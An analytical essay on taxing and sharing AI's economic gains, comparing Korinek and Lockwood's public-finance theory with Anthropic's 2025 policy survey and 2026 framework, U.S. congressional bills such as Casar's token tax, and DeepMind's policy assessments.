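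The 4 percent figure depends on a convenient assumption about how people weigh consumption now against consumption later. With other standard values and the same 20 percent growth, Korinek and Lockwood get a rate of about 11 percent, which would bring in roughly $13 trillion. The rate is higher because people who expect to be far richer in the future have good reason to want more of the money now.

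Matthew Weinzierl, an economist at Harvard Business School, commented on an early draft. His *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025) separates two versions of this stage. If people still control the AI, they live amid abundance, and a tax that slightly slows investment does them little harm. Most countries already tax dividends, capital gains and corporate profits despite the theory against it. Weinzierl thinks such taxes help to make an economic system legitimate, and that this benefit may far exceed the cost in lost investment. If people no longer control the AI, he asks why it would let them tax it. This question falls outside the model, which assumes that a government can collect taxes from an entity that owns all the capital in the economy.

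### Where Anthropic's document departs from the theory

Anthropic describes both stages in its entry on AI taxes. It explains that a token tax suits a world in which humans are the main consumers, and that compute taxes distort investment but might become the better choice once AI systems consume much of the economy's resources. There are problems with how Anthropic justifies these taxes and how it categorizes them.

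Anthropic's introduction to the moderate scenario justifies taxes on automation as a way to "offset negative externalities imposed on displaced workers", meaning harm that the automating firms do not pay for. Korinek and Lockwood's model does not address that harm. A footnote in *Public finance in the age of AI* limits the analysis to raising revenue, and the token tax they recommend exempts business use, which is where displacement happens. The tax would apply to a student who asks a chatbot for help with an essay but not to a retailer that replaces its call center with AI.

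The argument about harm to workers comes from other work, which the paper summarizes separately. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) ask how governments could guide innovation toward technologies that raise demand for labor. A tax on robots, for example, gives firms a reason to develop tools that make workers more productive instead of machines that replace them. The benefits of steering innovation are larger where the safety net works badly. They grow at first as technology devalues labor, but shrink past a critical point, when redistribution becomes the better policy.

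A government has to tax the retailer's $1 million purchase if it wants to influence firms' behavior, but should exempt it if it wants to raise money efficiently. It therefore needs to settle the tax's purpose before deciding who should pay.

The timing differs too:

| Tool | Anthropic's scenario | Korinek and Lockwood, September 2025 | Korinek and Lockwood, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token taxes | Moderate | First stage | First stage |
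| Compute taxes | Moderate | Second stage | Mainly second stage |
| Consumption taxes such as VAT | Fast | First stage | First stage |
| Sovereign wealth funds | Fast | Both stages | Before the first stage |

The third column comes from the workshop slides for *Public finance in the age of AI*, the version available when Anthropic wrote its document. Anthropic could not have followed a January paper on public funds, but the September slides already placed compute taxes in the last stage. Steering would be a better reason to consider these taxes earlier, since it works only while labor still has value to protect. In its entry on them, Anthropic argues from revenue instead, though its June 2026 framework cites Korinek and Stiglitz's paper.

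*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) offers a different test of when to tax AI. In its model, AI competes mainly with cognitive workers rather than manual ones. While cognitive work pays better, AI narrows the pay gap between the two groups and makes redistribution easier, so the best policy is to subsidize AI. Once AI has lowered cognitive pay so far that cognitive workers consider manual jobs, more AI widens the gap in the other direction, and a tax becomes optimal. A universal basic income does not change either result.

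This is awkward for a scenario defined by measurable wage declines. If analysts' pay fell from $90,000 to $70,000 while care workers earned $40,000, the model's logic would still favor a subsidy. Growiec and colleagues give no tax rate or date, and workers in their model cannot lose their jobs or retrain for the other type of work. Their result is mainly a warning that falling wages alone do not justify a tax on AI.

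### Value-added taxes

Anthropic quotes John Horton's argument that VATs are "non-distortionary and to an extent, self-enforcing". The second claim rests on the credit businesses receive for the tax on their purchases. A shop that wants to reclaim the tax on its supplies needs an invoice from the supplier, and that invoice makes it hard for the supplier to hide the sale. Households can't reclaim the tax, so they lack this reason to ask for an invoice and may pay a plumber in cash. Anthropic adds that VAT records would give governments detailed information about trade between businesses, which would be useful in a period of rapid change.

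Calling a VAT "non-distortionary" is too strong. It leaves firms' production methods and people's saving decisions largely alone, but it lowers what an hour's wage will buy, so it discourages work much as an income tax does. It also favors unpaid work people do for themselves. *Public finance in the age of AI* gives the example of washing dishes by hand instead of buying a dishwasher. The case for a VAT grows stronger in the first stage because the effect on work matters less as labor becomes less important to the economy.

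The usual objection is that a consumption tax takes a larger share of income from poorer households, because they spend more of what they earn. At a 10 percent rate, a household that spends its entire income of $33,000 a year gets $30,000 worth of goods and pays $3,000 in tax, or about 9 percent of its income. A household with $330,000 that saves half pays $15,000, less than 5 percent. The usual remedy is to return part of the revenue in equal payments. A payment of $3,000 to each household would cancel the first one's tax and reduce the second's net tax to $12,000.

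Other designs aim at the same result. Korinek and Lockwood mention taxing each household's income minus its net savings, with higher rates for households that spend more. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, suggest excluding moderate amounts of consumption from a VAT so that it falls mainly on people who own a lot of capital. They also see an advantage in a consumption tax if governments act late, because it can still tax fortunes that people have already made from AI but not yet spent.

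Weinzierl doubts that a move toward consumption taxes would be very disruptive. Most rich countries already have a VAT, and American tax breaks for saving make the income tax resemble a consumption tax for most households. Korinek and Lockwood accept much of this in their January paper. Weinzierl worries more about the people who lose their occupations. Korinek and Lockwood would give everyone the same payment, but he would rather subsidize work, including currently unpaid tasks that mean a great deal to the people who do them. They reply that payments should depend on work only if it has benefits that people overlook when they choose for themselves, such as social ties or a structure to the day.

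Americans seem to lean toward Weinzierl's view. In a survey of 12,000 people that Dynan and colleagues cite, respondents considered a world where machines did almost all paid work. In that world, 39 percent preferred guaranteed public jobs and 31 percent preferred a monthly payment to every adult. Cost is another obstacle to large universal payments, because giving each person $15,000 a year would take more than $5 trillion annually.

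### Public funds with stakes in AI

A sovereign wealth fund would give the public part of AI's profits through ownership. *Public finance in the age of AI* argues for one mainly as insurance. If AI stalls, the shares return little, but wages and the taxes on them hold up. If AI takes over much of the economy, labor tax revenue falls just as the shares become valuable. Buying shares also doesn't discourage investment the way taxing the normal return on capital does.

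Dynan and colleagues also see some practical advantages in public ownership stakes over taxes. A narrow majority in Congress can cut a tax rate, but giving up an ownership stake would face larger political and legal obstacles. Companies also work hard to shrink their taxable profit in order to leave more for shareholders, who would include the public if it held a stake.

The fund could easily overpay. Share prices already reflect what investors expect of AI, so a fund that buys today earns an unusual profit only if AI does better than that. If a company will be worth either $2 trillion or nothing, with equal odds, and sells for $1 trillion, the fund breaks even on average. The investment is therefore not a source of free revenue, though it still serves as insurance because it pays out when workers need the money. If the fund waited for dramatic job losses before buying, as Anthropic's fast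 scenario might suggest, it would probably pay a price that already includes much of the gain.

Some of that gain may also come before ordinary investors can buy shares. Dynan and colleagues cite an estimate that private companies' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. A fund could invest in such companies early, as venture capitalists do, but it would need rare skills and would have some very public failures. Borrowing to buy shares would be a leveraged bet with public money. If the fund took shares from AI companies as a tax, someone would have to decide which companies count as AI companies.

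Politicians may also want to use the fund for their own ends. An active fund could favor firms with friends in government or press companies to serve unrelated goals. Anthropic presents the power to "shape the sector's behavior" as an advantage, but it also creates this risk. A passive fund that tracks the whole market is safer, though Dynan and colleagues recognize that the rules keeping it passive might erode. A passive fund would also have a smaller share of its money in AI companies, which weakens the insurance.

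Emma Casey, Emma Rockall and Helena Roy proposed the AI Bond for the Centre for British Progress. It is meant to ensure enough investment in "the AI stack" and to spread the returns across Britain, even if research jobs stayed in a few cities such as London. These aims can conflict, because the investments that most help British industry may not earn the most for the public.

Britain has since acted on the first aim. In April 2026 the government launched Sovereign AI, a £500 million fund for promising startups. It had invested in three of them by July, according to EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI* (2026). The fund is worth about £7 for each person in Britain, so even a tenfold return would do little to replace lost wages. But Dynan and colleagues see a case for starting small, because a government can enlarge an existing fund faster than it can create one. They also suggest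 a law that would automatically start share purchases once capital's share of income passed a set level, a kind of numerical threshold that Anthropic's scenarios lack.

### Whether AI would shrink government revenue

The first-stage theory describes an economy in which labor's share of income has fallen far. For the nearer term, John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab estimate that rapid AI growth would raise federal revenue by up to $216 billion, or 3.3 percent, in 2030. The gain would be roughly twice as large if labor and capital kept their 2026 shares of income, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026), so the shift toward capital reduces the gain but does not turn it into a loss.

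The loss arises because the top federal rate is 37 percent on wages but 21 percent on corporate profit and 23.8 percent on long-term capital gains. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) compares the $216 billion with an expected deficit of $2.2 trillion that year, and reports that revenue would change little if AI adds to growth only slowly. ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026) calls the concern overstated. It argues that the tax base would erode only if labor's share fell dramatically for many years, and that this is unlikely because displaced workers tend to find other work. That is a fair reading of the past, but it assumes away the case Korinek and Lockwood study.

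Longer projections show the same pattern on a larger scale. In the most disruptive scenario that Dynan and colleagues examine, productivity grows one percentage point faster each year for three decades, and all the extra income goes to wealthy owners of capital. Federal debt ends up 49 percentage points lower than the 175 percent of GDP it would otherwise reach. If part of the extra income went to high earners as wages, debt would end up 94 points lower than that baseline, and below today's level.

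Even these improvements may not last. In Dynan and colleagues' mildest scenario, debt falls by 39 points, of which 30 come from government spending growing more slowly than the economy and only 2 from higher revenue relative to GDP. Congress has historically let most such spending grow with the economy, so they call the improvement partly illusory. Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, reach a similar conclusion over a shorter period. A very large productivity boost could cut deficits by about 5 percent of GDP by 2036, but longer lives, aid for displaced workers, the shift toward capital and higher interest rates could offset more than half of that.

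Europe could be worse off, because its governments pay for more services that depend on human labor. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, model the European Union and find that automation could raise output by 12 percent and still increase deficits by nearly 1 percent of the economy's value added. Deficits would rise if health care, education and similar services expanded in line with demand. If governments held the amount of these services fixed, deficits would fall by 1.5 percent. The model leaves out any rise in unemployment, which would add to the pressure on public budgets.

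In the American projections, as in the European one, much of the problem comes from taxing capital of any kind more lightly than labor. Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* therefore favors better taxation of capital income over a new tax on AI alone. Gamage's reforms are one version of this approach, which is compatible with Korinek and Lockwood's theory if the extra tax falls on rents, such as monopoly profits from AI, and spares the normal return that makes investment worthwhile.

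## Expert and political responses, and Anthropic's own revision

Anthropic's October 2025 document drew little direct comment. Several of the ideas it surveyed, especially taxes on AI, became political issues in 2026, but that debate was not about the document itself.

### Direct reactions and the conflict of interest

American Compass, whose own training grant is the first of the nine ideas, recommended the document. The response was less friendly on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, where a thread compared Anthropic's exercise to Volkswagen writing pollution rules. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that reduced emissions only during official tests. The complaint is that a company should not design the response to harm it profits from.

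The AI taxes do not fit the charge of self-interest well, because Anthropic acknowledged that they would cut its own revenue. But the sacrifice is smaller than it looks, since a tax on every AI company gives none of them an advantage, and customers would pay part of it through higher prices. Anthropic also proposed these taxes only for a scenario that had not occurred.

The charge of self-interest fits the proposal for faster permits much better. Anthropic needs data centers and electricity, and it recommended this change in its own voice for nearly any scenario. It therefore asked for the measure that helps it now and left the costly ones for later. Self-interest would produce that order, but so would an honest belief that taxes on a useful technology need a strong justification. One contributor's ties to Anthropic have also grown. By June 2026, Korinek listed the Anthropic Institute among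 his affiliations in *Transformative AI* (Korinek, 2026), with a disclaimer that his views were his own.

### The argument over AI taxes

The economists Brian Albrecht and Max Gulker have argued against compute taxes, and the Tax Foundation objects that taxing AI would slow its adoption. Slower adoption is a loss if AI mainly makes workers more productive, but some supporters of the tax would consider it a benefit if AI mainly replaces them.

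David Friedman objects that tokens are a poor measure of value. A model might use as many tokens on a limerick as on finding a costly error in a contract. This is a problem for Mark Cuban's proposed charge of less than 50 cents per million tokens. At 50 cents, a model that sells for $10 per million tokens would become 5 percent more expensive, while one that sells for 50 cents would double in price. A tax set as a percentage of the price would avoid this disparity.

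The Tax Policy Center points out that a tax cannot both slow AI and raise much money. The more customers it drives away, the less is left to tax. A tax can do some of each, as cigarette taxes do because many smokers keep paying them, but lawmakers still have to choose which aim should determine the rate.

Supporters include the Nobel laureate economist Simon Johnson and Bill Gates. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Gates's complaint that the tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines". Gates wants to tax both tokens and robots, partly because the government would need other revenue if fewer people paid income tax. Michel replies that companies deduct wages in full, which answers much of the complaint about the tax code but not the worry about revenue. Gabriel Weinberg, who founded the search company DuckDuckGo, has said it would be willing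 to pay a 10 percent tax on its use of tokens.

Some advocates have other aims as well. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, lists taxes that could make data centers pay for the costs they impose on their neighbors, discourage layoffs and speculative investment, or limit the power of AI companies. The options include taxes on data centers, chips, data, AI products and automation, along with general tax reforms. Ramzanali does not recommend one approach. The case for each option depends on its purpose. For example, a tax on data centers' water use might be a good way to protect a town's supply but a poor way to replace lost payroll tax.

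### Representative Casar's bill

The most detailed token tax bill in Congress is the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced it in the House on 6 August 2026 with Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs. The House referred it to the Education and Workforce Committee and the Ways and Means Committee. If it does not become law before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

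According to PolicyRisk's *HR10044*, the tax on large AI companies would be 2 percent of the market value of the tokens they process or 3 percent of their revenue from AI services and certain dealings with related companies, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in revenue and tokens worth the same amount would owe $300 million, based on its revenue. If it provided so much free use that its revenue was only $4 billion, it would owe $200 million, based on its tokens. The token calculation therefore limits how far a company can reduce its tax by giving AI away.

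Those rates apply while unemployment is at or below 5 percent, and they rise with unemployment. The bill measures unemployment with U-4, which also counts people who have stopped looking for work because they believe there is none. Nobody has to prove that AI caused the job losses, which avoids a problem that Trade Adjustment Assistance had. But the tax would also rise in a recession that had nothing to do with AI.

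The money would pay for a new Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department. The agency would make grants to states, cities, tribes, nonprofits, unions and educational institutions. Representative Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) lists housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care among the work it would fund. PolicyRisk adds that up to 20 percent of the fund could go to existing federal training programs each year.

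Casar has answers to some of the objections. In The American Prospect, he argues that a token tax is workable because AI companies already track usage to bill their largest customers. His bill also taxes the value of tokens instead of their number, which answers much of Friedman's objection. It covers some companies that run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on their own machines, a problem Irwin and colleagues had left for further research. Such a company pays if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. An official would therefore again have to determine cause, such as whether a bank cut staff because of the model or for some other reason.

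The sponsors say the tax would save jobs as well as pay for new ones. At the starting rates, it would save few. If the AI company passed on the whole 3 percent, the insurer that replaced $10 million of wages with a $2 million AI service would pay $60,000 more and still save $7.94 million. The tax would work better as a way to raise money, though the amount would be limited at first. If the companies it covers had $100 billion in taxable revenue, it would raise $3 billion, enough to employ 50,000 people at $60,000 a job. One percentage point of American unemployment is about 1.7 million people.

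### Public ownership and other plans

Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would impose what Osmonbekov describes as a one-time 50 percent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and give Americans part ownership of the companies through shares. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that he envisions dividend payments and money for housing and other public needs. The Senate referred the bill to its Finance Committee on 18 June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026).

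Taking shares as a tax removes the risk that a public fund will overpay for them. Existing owners bear the cost, and investors in the next promising company may doubt that the tax will happen only once. The benefit to each person could also be modest for some time. If the shares were worth $1 trillion, they would come to about $2,900 for each of roughly 340 million Americans, and a 4 percent annual payout would give each less than $120.

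President Trump has also said that AI companies should share their gains. In June, he spoke of "giving back something to the public" and predicted that the companies would do it (Fortune, 2026). His remarks are much vaguer than Sanders's plan, but they show that sharing AI's profits appeals to people well beyond the left.

Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) attributes most of the tax plans to progressives ahead of the midterm elections. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI companies partly on the energy their data centers use. Senator Ron Wyden would change how data centers are taxed, add an excise tax and spend some of the revenue on displaced workers.

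Training and better data have drawn support from both parties. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, proposed a tax credit worth 30 percent of a company's spending on AI training, up to $2,500 per employee a year. The credit is narrower than Sharfuddin's proposal because it covers only subjects such as machine learning and prompt engineering. A separate bipartisan Senate bill would improve tracking of layoffs in which AI is a substantial factor and set up a study of a rapid retraining program.

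### What Anthropic kept, dropped and added

Anthropic published its Economic Policy Framework in June 2026, eight months after the survey. Brookings calls Anthropic the first leading AI developer to publish such a framework. The framework makes recommendations for the United States and has three tiers, which correspond to unemployment of about 5 percent, about 10 percent, and higher than any historical peak.

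| October 2025 idea | June 2026 framework |
|---|---|
| 1. Training grants | Kept in tier 1, for programs tied to employers and to sectors with strong demand |
| 2. Tax breaks for retraining and keeping staff | Partly kept in tier 1, as a credit for moving workers into substantially different roles |
| 3. Closing corporate tax loopholes | Dropped |
| 4. Faster permits | Dropped |
| 5. Adjustment assistance | Kept in tier 2, as aid to workers in hard-hit industries |
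| 6. Token or compute taxes | Moved to tier 3, as one possible source of revenue |
| 7. Sovereign wealth funds | Tier 3, as a possibility |
| 8. Value-added taxes | Not named; tier 3 mentions "broad-based consumption taxes" |
| 9. New revenue structures | Business wealth tax dropped; tier 3 mentions higher capital gains tax and taxes on the digital sector |

Anthropic became more cautious about AI taxes at a time when politicians were growing bolder about them. In October it had listed token and compute taxes for moderate disruption. In June it put them in tier 3, where it says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies". It mentions levies measured by tokens, compute or revenue in a single phrase and does not distinguish between taxing final use and taxing investment, as Korinek and Lockwood do.

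Every new source of revenue is in tier 3, while tiers 1 and 2 consist largely of measures that cost money. Anthropic accepts borrowing to support incomes during a sudden rise in unemployment, but wants ongoing funding for any lasting support. It also warns that the United States may have little room to borrow. In October, Gamage advised reforming taxes before a crisis, but the framework includes neither that advice nor his specific proposals.

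Anthropic dropped faster permits from its proposals, which weakens the charge that it uses worker policy to ask for favors. Its position on taxes is harder to judge. The company writes that it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share" in a future emergency, but it specifies no amount, and the offer costs it nothing today. Osmonbekov reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI answered questions about whether they supported the proposed AI taxes or public ownership.

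The most surprising addition, in tier 2, is that Anthropic would support rules and incentives to slow worker displacement if disruption exceeded the economy's ability to adapt. It cites Korinek and Stiglitz's argument for steering technology when redistribution works badly. It insists that the rules apply to every firm, because a company that slowed down alone would lose its market to rivals. This is a concession from a company that sells the technology, although it too depends on conditions that may never arise.

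### Help for workers in the new framework

Wage insurance is now a tier 1 measure. Anthropic cites the favorable American evidence but adds that studies in Canada and Germany are less encouraging. Tier 1 also includes easier entry to licensed occupations and better systems for matching people with jobs.

Its main tier 1 proposal is to expand the capital accounts that the federal government already opens for newborns to more people, starting with young adults and workers in exposed occupations. People could withdraw money for retraining or relocation. The accounts can currently hold only index funds, and Anthropic wants to allow stakes in AI companies. Those stakes would give workers some insurance if AI companies prospered at their expense. They would also create a new group of shareholders with an interest in the success of AI companies, including Anthropic.

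Anthropic admits that these accounts grow slowly. A $1,000 deposit earning 6 percent a year would be worth about $1,800 after ten years, which is less than one month of a typical full-time wage.

At 10 percent unemployment, Anthropic's priority becomes unemployment insurance. The federal program that extends benefits in bad times can start late and unevenly, so Congress has repeatedly passed emergency extensions. Anthropic suggests making extensions automatic and uniform across states. It cites evidence that longer benefits during the Great Recession and the pandemic did little to discourage people from looking for work. People who had used up their benefits, or could not find a first job, could receive monthly payments for basic needs. Those who took jobs in fields with shortages, such as health care and child care, would receive more. These higher payments are close to Weinzierl's preference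 for subsidizing work over paying everyone the same amount.

In tier 3, benefits would gradually stop depending on past pay. Suppose unemployment insurance replaced half of wages, so that a former analyst received $45,000 a year and a former cleaner $17,500. Anthropic thinks such a gap becomes harder to justify when people are out of work for years, and would move both benefits toward a common floor. Universal basic income is one possible next step. Anthropic warns that earlier measures could become harmful at this stage if they tied income more closely to employment, and expects to phase some of them out.

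### The unemployment thresholds

The tiers' unemployment figures give officials something to agree on, which the October scenarios did not. Unemployment was a little over 4 percent in early 2026, below even the tier 1 figure, and about 10 million more people would have to be unemployed to reach tier 2. Anthropic thinks the tier 1 measures make sense in almost any scenario, so they could still be adopted while unemployment is below the tier 1 figure.

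The unemployment rate can miss a good deal of harm. If 10 of every 100 people in the labor force are looking for work, the rate is 10 percent. If five of them stop looking, it falls to 5.3 percent, and the country appears to have returned to tier 1 although nobody has found a job. Casar's use of U-4 partly corrects this error. Anthropic would also watch labor force participation, underemployment, wages and labor's share of income, but it sets no thresholds for them.

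The upper threshold is vague because Anthropic does not specify which unemployment peak it means. Official monthly unemployment peaked at 14.8 percent in 2020, while estimates for the Great Depression reach about 25 percent. Forecasts of job displacement also do not translate directly into these tiers. In *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim 2026), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, a noted skeptic about AI's effect on productivity, considers 10 percent job displacement likely within a decade. If most of those workers found new jobs within months, unemployment might never approach 10 percent.

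### Amodei's essay and the company's money

Dario Amodei published the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) alongside the framework. He suggests that governments could pay for a universal basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains, but his suggestion applies only if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor on a large scale. He does not define the relevant companies or mention a token tax. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) reported that he had called on governments to tax AI companies, which is stronger than what he wrote.

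For the near term, Amodei favors wage insurance, training grants and incentives to avoid layoffs. He would accept the resulting inefficiencies because he expects AI's productivity gains to offset them. He also thinks hostility to data centers is largely an outlet for wider economic fears. If he is right, faster permits would do little to reduce that hostility.

Anthropic committed $350 million at the same time, compared with the $10 million it had pledged the previous fall. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a company announcement with the same title as the essay, divides this into $200 million for research and $150 million for a national fellowship program for people early in their careers. The research fund will pay for large trials and evaluations of promising policies, which could fill some gaps in the evidence, such as whether wage insurance works for people under 50. The commitment is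 too small to support displaced workers on a large scale, since even the modest adjustment program in the October document would cost $700 million a year.

### The DeepMind assessments

*Economic Policy for AGI*, by Google researchers Jacobs and Imas (2026), takes a different approach to the same problem. It evaluates eleven policies for an economy with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. The essay is dated July 2026 and appears on the website of the DeepMind Institute, a forum that opened on 16 September, according to *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026). The institute describes its essays as conversation starters that do not represent Google's official view, so this essay is not a company position, unlike Anthropic's framework.

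Jacobs and Imas use four criteria: welfare and resilience, agency and democratic empowerment, feasibility, and durability across scenarios. Anthropic's October grouping relied mainly on the last. Considering agency separately can change how policies compare. A monthly government payment and a dividend from shares might give a family the same income, but a legislature can cut the payment more easily than it can take back shares the family owns.

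A Google DeepMind paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, covers 24 labor, welfare and tax policies for scenarios ranging from mild disruption to a theoretical economy without human labor. It evaluates them with an automated system of multiple agents, which can compare many options quickly but cannot show how real workers and employers would respond. The paper recommends starting with a negative income tax, supported by industrial policy. Under such a tax, the government pays people with low incomes and reduces the payment as they earn more. For example, if the payment started at $12,000 and fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned, a person who earned $10,000 would receive $7,000, and payments would end once earnings reached $24,000.

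A negative income tax is not among Anthropic's nine ideas or mentioned in the June framework. It would avoid some of the difficulties with thresholds and causes, because a worker whose pay fell far enough would receive more money regardless of the national unemployment rate or whether AI was responsible. But at these rates, an analyst whose salary fell from $90,000 to $40,000 would receive nothing, while wage insurance would replace part of the loss.
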